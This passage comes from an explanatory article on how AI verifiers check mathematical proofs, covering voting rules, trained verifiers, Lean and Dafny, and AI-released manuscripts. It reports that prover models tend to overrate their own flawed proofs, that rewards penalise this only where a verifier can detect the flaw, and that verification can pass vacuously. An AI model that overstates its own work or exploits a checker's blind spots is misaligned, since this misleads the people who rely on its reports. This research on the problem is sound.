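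With so few errors, the size of the advantage is very uncertain. The scores also depend partly on GPT-5.5's judgement, because it decided which objections matched the referees'. The precision figures assume that the referees listed every error, but a referee who rejects a proof for one fatal flaw has little reason to list the others. The results do not include a true positive rate (TPR) for whole proofs, and three correct proofs would be far too few to estimate one.

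The instructions may have made the test easier too. The plain judge's prompt illustrates a well-stated objection with a cited result that holds for almost every x when the proof needs it for every x. The referees had found this same flaw in ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to the problem about random differential equations. If the developers wrote their prompts with these proofs in mind, both methods may do worse on unfamiliar proofs.

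### Errors and costs that come from splitting

Checking more steps creates more opportunities for false alarms. Suppose a verifier wrongly objects to each sound step with probability f, independently of the others, and rejects the proof after any objection. It then accepts a valid proof of n steps with probability

(1 − f)^n

If f, the chance of wrongly rejecting a valid step, is 1%, the verifier accepts 90% of valid ten-step proofs but only 61% of valid fifty-step proofs. A step-level method therefore needs a way to dismiss mistaken objections, such as Sun's confirmation phase or the calibrator in pseudo-formalization.

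Barkallah and colleagues changed one part of their method at a time to measure how much each contributes, using the olympiad solutions in Hard2Verify.

| Change to the method | Result |
|---|---|
| Skip the comparison of blocks with the original | Slightly worse, about a quarter cheaper |
| Judge the whole rewritten proof in one call | Worse than the full method, better than a plain judge |
| Treat every objection from the block checks as correct | Worse than a plain judge |
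| Check each original step separately, with the whole solution in view | More precise, but took about 56 calls to match the recall of one plain call |
| Check each original step with only the problem in view | Worse still, in both precision and recall |

Splitting alone therefore doesn't explain the improvement. Much of it seems to come from the rewriting, which makes the assumptions and claims in each part of the proof explicit. Judging steps in isolation works especially badly because the verifier cannot tell whether an earlier mistake has affected them.

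Rewriting a proof can introduce errors. If the model repairs a gap without saying so, the block checks will approve an argument the author never gave. If it drops a justification, they will report a gap that isn't in the original. The calibrator can catch a false report by looking at the original, but a repaired gap may produce no objection for it to examine.

For the First Proof test, the developers told the model not to add support for unsupported assertions when rewriting a solution. They also added a check of the complete rewrite against the original, looking for lost definitions or changes such as "almost every" becoming "every". The same model does the rewriting and the checking, so it may miss its own misreadings. To save money, the developers made only one rewrite of each solution and used it in every run, so any distortion the check missed would affect all the runs.

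An olympiad solution has about ten blocks, so one run of pseudo-formalization takes roughly 22 calls to the model: one to rewrite the solution, ten to compare the blocks with the original, ten to check them and one to calibrate. A plain judge takes one call, so pseudo-formalization uses much more computation when the two methods are compared at the same number of runs. The extra computation probably doesn't explain its advantage on First Proof, where more runs barely helped the plain judge. Sun's paper doesn't report how much computation its method uses, but acknowledges that sorting each step's premises and sources makes the agent write more.

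### Missing cases and changed theorems

A proof can fail even if every stated step is sound. In the first section's false proof about connected graphs, the reasoning is correct for the graphs built by adding a vertex, but the proof relies on the unstated assumption that this produces every larger graph.

Whether a step-level verifier detects the error depends on how it words the final claim. The step passes if the claim is that the enlarged graph is connected, but fails if the claim is that every graph of that size with an edge at each vertex is connected, because the verifier must then check whether the construction produces all such graphs, and it does not. Pseudo-formalization makes the second wording more likely because each block must state its full conclusion, but the model doing the rewriting could still use the first.

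Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, calls this problem the completeness blind spot. Substituting x = 2 into the equation x² = 4 confirms that 2 is a solution, but repeating the check won't reveal that −2 is another. To check that a proof covers every case, a verifier has to work out from the theorem which cases it includes, then look for each one in the proof.

Barkallah and colleagues added a check of this kind to both methods in the First Proof test. It compares the original problem with what the submission proves, assuming the supporting results are true. A proof fails if it adds an assumption, reaches a weaker conclusion, handles only some of the required cases or proves a different statement. In the metric geometry problem, for example, the system from the University of California, Los Angeles, proved a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts. Even a careful check of that proof's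 steps would not have shown that it left the problem unsolved.

A coverage check can also go wrong when it uses another proof as its standard. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) describes an AI judge that compared AI-written proofs with human ones and reported 29 errors, of which experts confirmed 26. In the other three, the judge reported that a case was missing because a longer human proof included it, but the theorem did not require that case.

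Sometimes it takes an expert to decide how much of a question a proof must answer. One second-round First Proof problem asked for which probabilities p a certain inequality always holds. The full answer is unknown, and the mathematicians who set the problem had proved the inequality only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil, a system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, proved it for p = 1/k for every positive whole number k, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. It also proved that the inequality fails for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. All three referees asked only for minor revisions, but a proof that covers only some values of p should fail under the instructions for the theorem check.

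## Repeated checks and verifiers trained on expert marking

Step-level methods change what the verifier reads. Two other approaches, which the strongest systems use together, can leave the proof whole. One combines several verdicts on the same proof, and the other trains the verifier on proofs that experts have marked.

### Majority votes and unanimous votes

A language model's output is partly random, so the same verifier may accept a proof on one run and reject it on the next. Majority voting accepts a proof if more than half of the runs accept it, while pessimistic verification accepts it only if every run does.

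Both are versions of a rule that accepts a proof when at least k of n passes do. If each pass accepts with probability a, independently of the others, the rule accepts with probability

Σ C(n, j) a^j (1 − a)^(n − j), summed over j from k to n

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j passes out of n. For correct proofs a is the TPR, and for flawed proofs it is 1 − TNR. When all n passes must accept, the formula gives

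TPR after n passes = TPR^n

TNR after n passes = 1 − (1 − TNR)^n

When every pass must accept, each extra pass therefore raises the TNR and lowers the TPR. Majority voting raises a rate that starts above 0.5 and lowers one that starts below it. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 38% of the flawed proofs in Kong and colleagues' VerifierBench. If passes were independent, a majority vote of five would reject 28% of them, while requiring all five to accept would reject 91%.

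### Eight passes that mostly agree

Real passes are far from independent. Kong and colleagues used eight passes and a unanimity rule in the verifier they trained for AdvancedMathBench. They measured the effect on 94 proofs held out from training. The table compares their percentages with the formula's predictions.

| Rule | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, measured | 81.4 | 77.0 |
| At least 5 of 8, if independent | 95.6 | 98.1 |
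| All 8, if independent | 19.3 | 99.999 |
| All 8, measured | 79.4 | 85.0 |

If the passes had been independent, they would have caught nearly every flawed proof and rejected four-fifths of the correct ones. They did neither because they mostly gave the same verdicts.

If the one-pass rates are averages over the same eight passes, the figures also indicate how often the passes made the same mistakes. All eight passes accepted 15% of the flawed proofs, and a single pass accepted 23% on average. So about two-thirds of the flawed proofs that a single pass accepted were accepted by all eight. Similarly, about 21% of the correct proofs were rejected at least once, and a single pass rejected 19% on average, so a correct proof that was rejected at all was usually rejected by seven or eight passes.

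Repeating a check helps with flaws that the verifier detects only some of the time, but not with flaws it never detects. Repeated passes mostly agreed with each other, which is why requiring unanimity lowered the true positive rate (TPR) by only two points.

### Checking smaller pieces on each pass

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, gave the unanimity rule its name and tested it against majority voting on olympiad proofs. Majority voting made almost no difference however many passes they used, while unanimity kept improving the results. They also tried varying what each pass looks at:

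- The simple version repeats the same check of the whole proof.
- The vertical version cuts the proof into short chunks and has the verifier concentrate on one chunk per pass.
- The progressive version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops at the first error. With n rounds it needs at most 2^n − 1 checks.

The progressive version performed best for the amount of computation it used. With GPT-5-mini as the verifier and up to seven checks on each of 1,000 proofs, the TNR rose from about 66% (inferred from the published Balanced F1) to 82%, while the TPR fell from 92% to 85%. The gain in TNR was larger than Kong and colleagues got by repeating the same check eight times, possibly because checks of different passages are less likely to miss the same errors. The verifiers and proofs also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

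Some of the drop in TPR may come from errors in the expert labels. Huang and colleagues reread 20 proofs that the dataset's experts had marked correct and GPT-5 had rejected. GPT-5 had found a critical error that the experts had missed in nine of them and a minor error in another nine. Its other two objections were baseless. With the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were baseless. Requiring unanimity is therefore safer with a strong verifier, whose objections usually identify real errors. But the researchers reread only proofs that the verifier had rejected and the experts had passed, so correcting those labels could only improve the verifier's score.

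They also put the verifier in a loop that revised each solution until it passed. On the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 13 of 42 points without the loop, 17 with twelve whole-proof checks, and 22 with progressive checks. The progressive checks used a quarter fewer tokens than the whole-proof checks. The team marked these solutions themselves, and six problems are too few to settle how the methods rank.

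### Ensembles of prompts

Another way to make passes less alike is to give each one different instructions. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* builds a verifier from 12 error-hunting prompts, with which gpt-oss-120b found nearly all of 140 known errors. The original prompts were too strict to use unchanged, and some rejected more than a third of correct proofs. So Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran a second automated search for a set of prompts and a voting threshold that maximised balanced accuracy.

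The resulting ensemble makes 12 calls. Five use the same general grading prompt, and the other seven use specialised prompts for tasks such as checking each step in turn, checking the conditions of theorems, and arguing against the proof. A proof passes if at least 8 of the 12 calls accept it, so one overstrict call cannot make a correct proof fail on its own.

One of the earlier error-hunting prompts, "Proof Repair", uses judges' tendency to fill gaps in a proof themselves. It tells the model to look for repairs and to reject the proof if any are needed.

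*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* reports that the ensemble raised the balanced accuracy of a small open model, Qwen3.5-35B, from 75.5% to 85.2% on ProofBench, a set of olympiad proofs. This was higher than single calls to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The share of proofs on which three repeated runs gave the same verdict rose from 77% to 92%. The search had used only gpt-oss-120b, so the prompts also worked on a model they were not written for. The ensemble needs 12 calls per proof, and it was tested only on proofs for olympiad-level problems.

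Simply mixing judges is less reliable. When *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* averaged the scores of several models to pick the best of eight proofs, the combined score generally did no better than the best of those models alone.

### Training on verdicts and reasons

Voting can only combine what the verifier already notices. Training is meant to help it notice more. In the usual method, experts mark a collection of proofs, and reinforcement learning rewards the model when its verdict matches the expert's.

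Under this reward, a verifier can reject a flawed proof for an invented reason and still earn full credit. Kong and colleagues therefore used meta-verification as a reward, in which a second model, gpt-oss-120b, compared each assessment with the expert's notes and gave the same partial credit as in VerifierBench's reason-checked scoring. They started from Intern-S2-Preview-35B and added one component at a time. The table gives percentages on the 94 held-out proofs, scored on the verdict alone.

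| Verifier | TPR | TNR | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B, untrained | 76.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| Trained with reward for the verdict only | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 |
| Trained with reward for reasons too | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 |
| With harder expert-marked proofs added | 56.8 | 79.8 | 66.4 |
| With repaired proofs added | 81.4 | 77.0 | 79.1 |
| With eight unanimous passes | 79.4 | 85.0 | 82.1 |
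| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for comparison | 65.0 | 75.8 | 69.9 |
| GPT-5.5-xhigh, for comparison | 63.2 | 80.0 | 70.6 |

Rewarding only the verdict mostly made the model stricter. Its true negative rate (TNR) rose 16 points, but its true positive rate (TPR) fell 11. Rewarding reasons raised TNR another 5 points without lowering TPR further, which suggests that the model got better at detecting errors and did not just become stricter.

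The harder proofs brought the expert-marked total to about 2,000. Since the team had chosen them for being error-prone, most were flawed, and the model learned to reject too many proofs. To correct this, the team had the models that wrote the flawed proofs revise them using the experts' suggested corrections. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 checked the revisions, and the team added the roughly 1,200 that passed to the training set as correct examples. This produced the largest gain in the table. A repaired proof may closely resemble the flawed original, so the pair probably helps the model learn what distinguishes them, though the experiment did not test this.

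The final verifier's Balanced F1 of 82.1 is well above GPT-5.5-xhigh's 70.6, but the test used only 94 proofs. If about half were correct and half flawed, each rate has a margin of error of 10 to 12 points, and the gain in TNR from the eight passes amounts to about four proofs. Kong and colleagues also gave reference solutions only to their own pipeline, which may account for part of its lead. They held out proofs but do not say that they also held out problems, so the verifier may have trained on other proofs of the same problems. Such overlap would matter little for the verifier's intended job of scoring new proofs of AdvancedMathBench problems, but it would matter a great deal to someone who wants to check a proof of something new.

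An earlier experiment suggests that a verifier may learn little mathematics from verdicts alone. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* trained another open model, Qwen3-30B, on the human labels of the Open Proof Corpus. On a harder set of olympiad proofs, the share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 23% to 54%. But the untrained model reached 58% with a stricter prompt, while accepting slightly fewer of the correct proofs. On problems with a known final answer, the share of accepted solutions with the right answer rose only from 60% to 63%. The paper attributes these results to the model learning to penalise missing justifications and set a better threshold, without getting better at judging the mathematics.

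### A prover trained against a verifier

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, used a trained verifier to train a prover, and then used the prover's output to improve the verifier. Experts first scored a set of AI-written proofs 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fatally flawed. They also scored the quality of the verifier's critiques, and this second set of marks trained a meta-verifier. The verifier's reward was then

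F × (1 − |s′ − s|) × M

where s is the expert's score for the proof, s′ is the verifier's, M is the meta-verifier's score for the critique, and F is 1 if the answer has the required format and 0 otherwise. A verifier that gives the right score for an imaginary reason now earns little or nothing.

With this reward, the average quality of critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the verifier predicted scores only as accurately as before. The meta-verifier that supplied the reward also rated the critiques' quality, so these figures may overstate the improvement.

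The prover has to write a proof and then assess it. Shao and colleagues had noticed that a model asked to do both at once tended to call its proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. Their reward for the prover was

F × (0.76 s + 0.24 (1 − |s′ − s|) M)

where s is now the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the prover gives itself, and M is the quality of its self-assessment. If the verifier scores a proof 0 and the prover claims 1, the reward is 0. If the prover admits the failure and explains it correctly, it earns 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. But a flawed proof that fools the verifier can earn 1 as well, so the method discourages false claims only where the verifier can detect them.

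As the prover improved, it wrote proofs that the verifier found hard to judge, and marking them by hand became slow. The team replaced the experts with an automatic procedure:

1. The verifier assesses each new proof many times.
2. For every assessment that reports a problem, several meta-verification passes vote on whether the problem is real.
3. If enough of the assessments with the lowest score survive this vote, the proof gets that score.
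4. If no reported problem survives, the proof counts as correct. The procedure discards unclear cases or sends them to experts.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure did all the labelling. Shao and colleagues say that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but give no figure. The fourth step is the risky one, because if the verifier never detects a certain kind of flaw, proofs with that flaw enter the training set marked as correct, and the next verifier learns to accept them.

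In its highest-compute mode, the finished model kept revising a pool of proofs until one passed all 64 verification attempts. Experts found that it had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, and gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human scored 90. These results show that the prover is strong, but they don't measure how often the 64-pass rule accepts a wrong proof.

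### How strict unanimity can get

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) provides such a measurement. It describes a successor to DeepSeekMath-V2, an NVIDIA system that scored 30 of 42 points at the 2026 IMO, one more than the gold-medal threshold. The system follows DeepSeekMath-V2's search method but was trained without the reward for self-assessment. It uses three versions of the open model Nemotron 3 Ultra: the general release, one fine-tuned on worked examples, and one trained by reinforcement learning (RL). The search accepts a proof only if the fine-tuned and RL versions each grade it eight times and give it full marks every time.

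The researchers compared acceptance rules on 300 proofs from their own development problems, with many difficult cases among them. The table gives percentages.

| Verifier and rule | Flawed proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| General release, 8 of 8 | 31.6 | 22.8 |
| RL version, 8 of 8 | 12.4 | 64.2 |
| Fine-tuned version, 8 of 8 | 4.5 | 69.1 |
| RL and fine-tuned, 16 of 16 | 1.1 | 81.3 |
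| RL and fine-tuned, at least 14 of 16 | 17.0 | 59.4 |
| RL and fine-tuned, at least 12 of 16 | 25.4 | 30.9 |

Of the 25 proofs that the 16-pass rule accepted, 23 were correct. Relaxing the rule to 14 of 16 would have added about as many flawed proofs as correct ones. The fine-tuned and RL versions also each rejected flawed proofs that the other accepted. Used by itself, the fine-tuned version accepted eight flawed proofs. The RL version rejected six of those eight, while the general release rejected only two.

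A rule that rejects 81% of correct proofs is tolerable in a search, because a rejected proof stays in the pool and the system can revise it, whereas a false acceptance ends the search. The same rule would be nearly useless to a mathematician with one finished proof to check.

Even so, one proof with a badly wrong answer got full marks on all 24 passes, eight from each version. It relied on a symmetry that doesn't hold, and an explicit counterexample refutes its result. No voting rule over those passes could have rejected it and kept the other proofs.

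In this audit, a jury of three commercial models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), rather than human markers, decided what counted as correct. But the jury and the system's own verifier both valued the system's six IMO solutions at about 32 points, two more than the official graders gave. The whole excess came from problems 3 and 6, to which the graders gave one point each. Moshkov and colleagues conclude that the verifier and the jury probably miss some of the same errors. The unanimity rule did better, accepting only solutions to the other four problems, all of which received full marks.

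### Labels from other models

Expert marking is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use models to do it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote all 414,890 examples used to fine-tune the NVIDIA system, including 236,360 assessments of proofs. The new verifier may therefore learn to miss any errors that DeepSeek-V4-Pro consistently misses.

In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added human spot checks. They kept a proof only if five judgements from three models agreed, then had people check samples from each combination of problem source, prompt and generator. They discarded 12 of the 30 combinations they audited. In the rest, the models' labels matched the human labels 94.3% of the time on average, and the work took less than a twelfth of the estimated time for full marking. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting data improved from 71.6% to 76.8% accuracy on a separate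 human-marked test. However, the agreement filter removes the proofs on which judges disagree, which are the ones a verifier most needs to learn from.

Training a verifier on expert labels doesn't guarantee that it will do well on other test sets either. Yang and colleagues also tested OPC-R1-8B, which Dekoninck and colleagues had trained from the same base model on about 3,000 human-marked proofs from the Open Proof Corpus. The model scored 82.0% on the corpus's test set but 64.6% on Yang and colleagues' test set, seven points below the base model.

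Accidental patterns in the corpus may be one reason. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* tested a rule that rejects a proof if the problem contains the word "triangle" and otherwise accepts it only if the text contains three hyphens in a row. The rule was 65% accurate on the corpus's test set, more accurate than GPT-4.1. It works because models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, separated sections with hyphens. A verifier trained on such data can learn these patterns along with some mathematics, and a test set with the same patterns will not reveal this.

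Cheap labels that don't depend on a model's opinion would reduce both problems. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean, a program that mechanically checks proofs written in a formal language. A model writes each step of a proof in both ordinary prose and Lean's language. Lean finds the first formal step that fails, and the matching prose step and all later steps count as incorrect. This produced 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps, without human marking.

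A 4-billion-parameter verifier trained on these labels reached a balanced accuracy of 66% on IMO-GradingBench, a set of human-marked olympiad proofs. The same model trained on PRM800K, a large set of human step labels, reached 57%. PRM800K covers problems with short answers rather than proofs, so the advantage may come from the training material rather than from Lean. Four commercial models without such training scored between 81% and 85%.

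Lean's labels can also be wrong. A formal step can fail because of how the model wrote it, even when the mathematics is right, so a second model has to decide which failures are real errors. To check the labels, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 judge steps without seeing how they were labelled, then removed the error categories in which it judged most steps sound. In each of the two largest remaining categories, it still considered 13 of 30 supposedly faulty steps correct and justified. The trained verifier reads only ordinary prose, so its verdicts lack the certainty of a Lean check.

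## Formal proofs and the question of what was proved

Lean, which supplied the step labels for LeanPRM, is a proof assistant, a program that accepts a step in a formal proof only if fixed logical rules allow it. Confident wording therefore has no effect on whether a step is accepted. Taylor (2026), who uses Lean to check his own papers, writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that it is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians.

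Until very recently, writing formal proofs was "excruciatingly tedious" (*The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, 2026). AI models can now do this by autoformalisation, which translates ordinary mathematical text into a proof assistant's language. As a result, formal proofs have become much more common. The main doubt about them is whether the translation is correct.

### How Lean checks a proof

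A proof that the square of an odd number is odd takes four steps:

1. The author defines "odd". A natural number n is odd if there is a natural number k such that n = 2k + 1.
2. The author states the theorem. For every natural number n, if n is odd, then n × n is odd.
3. The author proves it. Take the k for which n = 2k + 1. Then n × n = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, so 2k² + 2k is the number that makes n × n odd.
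4. The kernel, a small program at Lean's core, checks every inference in the finished proof.

Authors usually write the third step as a series of commands called tactics. Lean displays what remains to be proved, and each tactic changes it. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026), who created the system, compares this to playing a game. The tactics assemble a complete proof for the kernel to check. The kernel treats the statement as a type, in the programming sense of a kind of data, and a valid proof as an item of that type. A person, a tactic or an AI model can produce the proof by any method, because a wrong proof fails the check.

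The false proof about connected graphs in the first section would fail in Lean because the induction rule requires an argument about an arbitrary graph with n + 1 vertices.

An author can still leave gaps by using the keyword "sorry" in place of a missing proof, or by adding an axiom to assume something without proving it. Lean can list both, so they are easy to find. A flaw in the kernel would be more serious. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that could let a false statement through, and could well have more. One safeguard is to export a proof and run it through independently written checkers. Lean's news page lists a public benchmark for such checkers, Lean Kernel Arena, which opened in 2026.

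A successful check shows that the formal statement has a valid proof, but not that the statement means what the author intended or that a written proof of the same theorem uses the same argument. The kernel receives only the formal text, so it cannot compare that text with the author's intention or the written proof.

### True statements with the wrong meaning

Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on. Subtracting one from another has to give a natural number, so Lean returns 0 whenever the result would otherwise be negative. The equation n − (n + 1) = 0 is therefore a theorem in Lean for every natural number n, although the answer in ordinary arithmetic is −1.

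This convention can make a formal statement worthless. Suppose someone wants to prove that a bank's software never lets an account go into debt, and writes the condition as balance − withdrawal ≥ 0, with both amounts as natural numbers. The proof takes one line, because no natural number is negative. The condition holds even if a customer with 100 in the account withdraws 500. With integers, which can be negative, the condition would be a real claim about the software.

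The order of words such as "every" and "some" can also change the meaning. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* gives an example from Flyspeck, the project that formally proved the Kepler conjecture. The conjecture says that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the usual pyramid stacking, which fills π/√18 of space, or about 74%. The project's result bounds a packing's density inside a ball of radius r by

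π/√18 + c/r

The intended statement has one constant c that works for every packing, but the version in the project lets c depend on the packing. The slip is fairly harmless because in both versions c/r shrinks to zero as the ball's radius r grows, so no packing has a limiting density above π/√18. Still, it happened in one of the most careful formalisations of its time, and mechanical checking could not have revealed it.

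### Fifty-five kilobytes for experts to read

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, all with Lean proofs. The proofs contained no unproved steps and used only the three standard axioms of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* measured how much of this release a person would need to read to find out what it proved. The proofs totalled 20.6 MB, and the separate files with the statements 55.6 KB, about a quarter of one per cent of the total.

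Those 55.6 KB of statement files are difficult to read. They contain 38 theorem statements and 218 custom definitions, many of them for notions that already have standard meanings. A result about the closest vector problem, which matters for cryptography, has 40 of these definitions, including its own versions of Turing machines and the class NP. The kernel does not check whether a definition matches its name. If the author defined "NP" wrongly, every proof about it could still pass, and a reader who trusted the name would misunderstand the result.

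One of the ten results, a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, shows how hard it can be to settle what a formal proof means. The conjecture concerns certain infinite groups and the algebras built from them. According to a critique that appeared within a day, the groups in the counterexample failed one of the conjecture's conditions. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique, which itself seemed to be machine-written, and other commentators found an apparent error in it. The dispute was still going on four weeks later. The release's records listed the result as "agent-reviewed", which apparently means that AI systems reviewed it.

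The kernel should have settled more of this dispute than it did. According to the paper, the formal statement includes the disputed condition and defines it in the standard way. The kernel has therefore checked that the groups satisfy it, and the critique can be right only if some other definition is wrong or the kernel failed. An expert still has to read the statement's 223 lines and 22 local definitions. One definition, for example, covers only some of the spaces on which a group can act, and the expert has to decide whether that restriction matters.

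The paper also argues that no software can take over this reading. To compare a formal statement with an informal question, a program needs a formal version of the question. Someone then has to decide whether that version is faithful, which is the original problem again. The argument goes back to the philosopher James Fetzer, who wrote in 1988 about proofs that computer programs work.

Fetzer's argument shows that people must judge meaning at some point, but they don't have to start over with every theorem. An author can prove in Lean that a new definition is equivalent to Mathlib's, which many mathematicians have already read and used. The paper recommends using library definitions wherever they exist. Authors can also test a definition by proving that it includes the standard examples and excludes the standard non-examples.

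AI models can do some of the comparing too, but they make mistakes. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 checked declarations. Other AI models had done most of the checking for faithfulness. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes Lean users who examined the results. According to Meta's paper, the system had formalised 56% of the target statements in one book, but one user could not find any without a fatal error. Another user found that, in the algebraic geometry material, the system had proved the parts already in Mathlib and failed on everything else. These are forum comments on a small part of the collection, so they don't give an overall error rate, but errors this basic suggest that the AI checks were weak.

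### Proofs about programs

The same problem arises when software proves that a program is correct. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. A programmer can attach an "ensures" clause, which states what a program's output must satisfy, and Dafny tries to prove that it always does. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, describe three ways for verification to fail, which they illustrate with a program that should return the largest number in a list:

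- **Acceptance.** Dafny rejects the program because it cannot complete the proof.
- **Connection to the specification.** Dafny accepts the program, but no "ensures" clause refers to the specification, the separate file that defines a correct output. The definition exists, but Dafny never has to prove that the program meets it.
- **Meaning of the specification.** An "ensures" clause does refer to the specification, but the specification is too weak. If it allows any output of at least 0, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes.

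To measure the second kind of failure, Vempaty and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write Dafny programs for three sets of coding problems, using a prompt from an earlier study. The last two columns give shares of the accepted programs.

| Problem set | Accepted by Dafny | Has any "ensures" clause | Has one that refers to the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
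| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.9% | 2.3% |

For most of these programs, Dafny proved only basic properties, such as that the program eventually stops. The prompt probably explains much of this, because its worked example had no "ensures" clause. The last column also understates how many programs had a useful "ensures" clause, since a clause can state a meaningful condition without referring to a separate specification. But even the middle column never exceeds 11%.

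In the HumanEval results, Dafny's acceptance of a program did not reliably show that the program was correct. Of 1,640 programs, 370 failed the stricter of two sets of tests, but Dafny rejected only 15 programs altogether. Its true negative rate (TNR), the share of flawed programs it rejected, was therefore at most 4%. Dafny was working correctly, but it had not been used to prove that the outputs were right.

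Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires every component to have a clause that refers to the specification. They tested it on two sets of problems in Rust, another programming language. Of the fully verified programs, 11.5% (124 of 1,080) failed hidden tests on one set and 14.8% (229 of 1,545) on the other. Weak specifications are a likely cause, but faults in the translation from Dafny to Rust or in the tests could also have contributed.

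A correct program can also have a weak specification, which ordinary tests of the program won't reveal. Vempaty and colleagues applied further checks to the 1,316 programs in the second set that were verified and also passed the tests. These included whether the specification accepted known correct outputs and rejected known wrong ones. Only 41% of the programs passed every check.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

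On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day. One had a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on a construction from it (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs or correct statements. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he expected people to find more errors.

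About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to Xena, but the three withdrawn ones had none. A complete formal proof would have exposed the mistake, because a step with the wrong sign does not follow from the one before it. The other two papers would also have failed, because they relied on a result without a valid proof, which Lean would have rejected.

The three papers share one error, so they count as a single case and are weaker evidence for formal proof than they appear. Also, 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so an error in a randomly chosen manuscript would probably have been in one of those anyway. The way the kernel works is a better reason to trust the formal results. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI also distinguished between the two groups, warning in its notes on the release that results without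 formal proofs might contain errors.

Lean code published with a paper does not always prove the paper's main result. According to a passage from Xena's post, quoted on Mathstodon by theHigherGeometer (2026), the code for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code does not even state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, in full generality, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code always proved the main result. It had published whatever code went with each paper, and some of the formalisations may have been unfinished.

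A reader therefore has to find the final theorem in the Lean file, compare it with the one in the paper, and look for missing proofs and added axioms. By mid-November, nobody had done these checks systematically for the whole release.

### The written and formal proofs for Navier–Stokes

Even if the formal statement is right, the written proof may follow a different argument from the formal one. Bastounis and colleagues found this in OpenAI's September 2026 proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite at some point. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's account that its agents took about 88 hours to find the proof and that GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to formalise and verify it in Lean.

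Scientific American reported that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" the proof's correctness. Bastounis and colleagues accept that Lean shows the theorem to be correct, but argue that this does not mean the written proof is correct.

The researchers first demonstrate the problem with a simple claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for every x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof, which factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which is never negative when x ≥ −1. The model returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors. This proved the theorem, but the written proof was still wrong.

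This happens because, in autoformalisation, the model usually keeps revising its formal proof until Lean accepts it as a proof of the theorem, and no step compares the result with the original argument. If the original has an error, the model has to depart from it to succeed. AI judges that fill in a missing step themselves make a similar mistake, but in autoformalisation the repaired argument is at least valid.

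Bastounis and colleagues then give two examples from the Navier–Stokes proof itself. One is a lemma about undoing a derivative. An operator N takes the derivative of a function in a fixed direction, and the lemma limits how large the function N⁻¹F can be when its derivative in that direction is F. Write ‖F‖ᵣ for the largest absolute value that F or any of its derivatives up to order r takes. The two versions are

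Written proof: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C × ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean proof: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K × ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

where C and K are constants that do not depend on F. The Lean version is weaker because it needs control over one more derivative of F.

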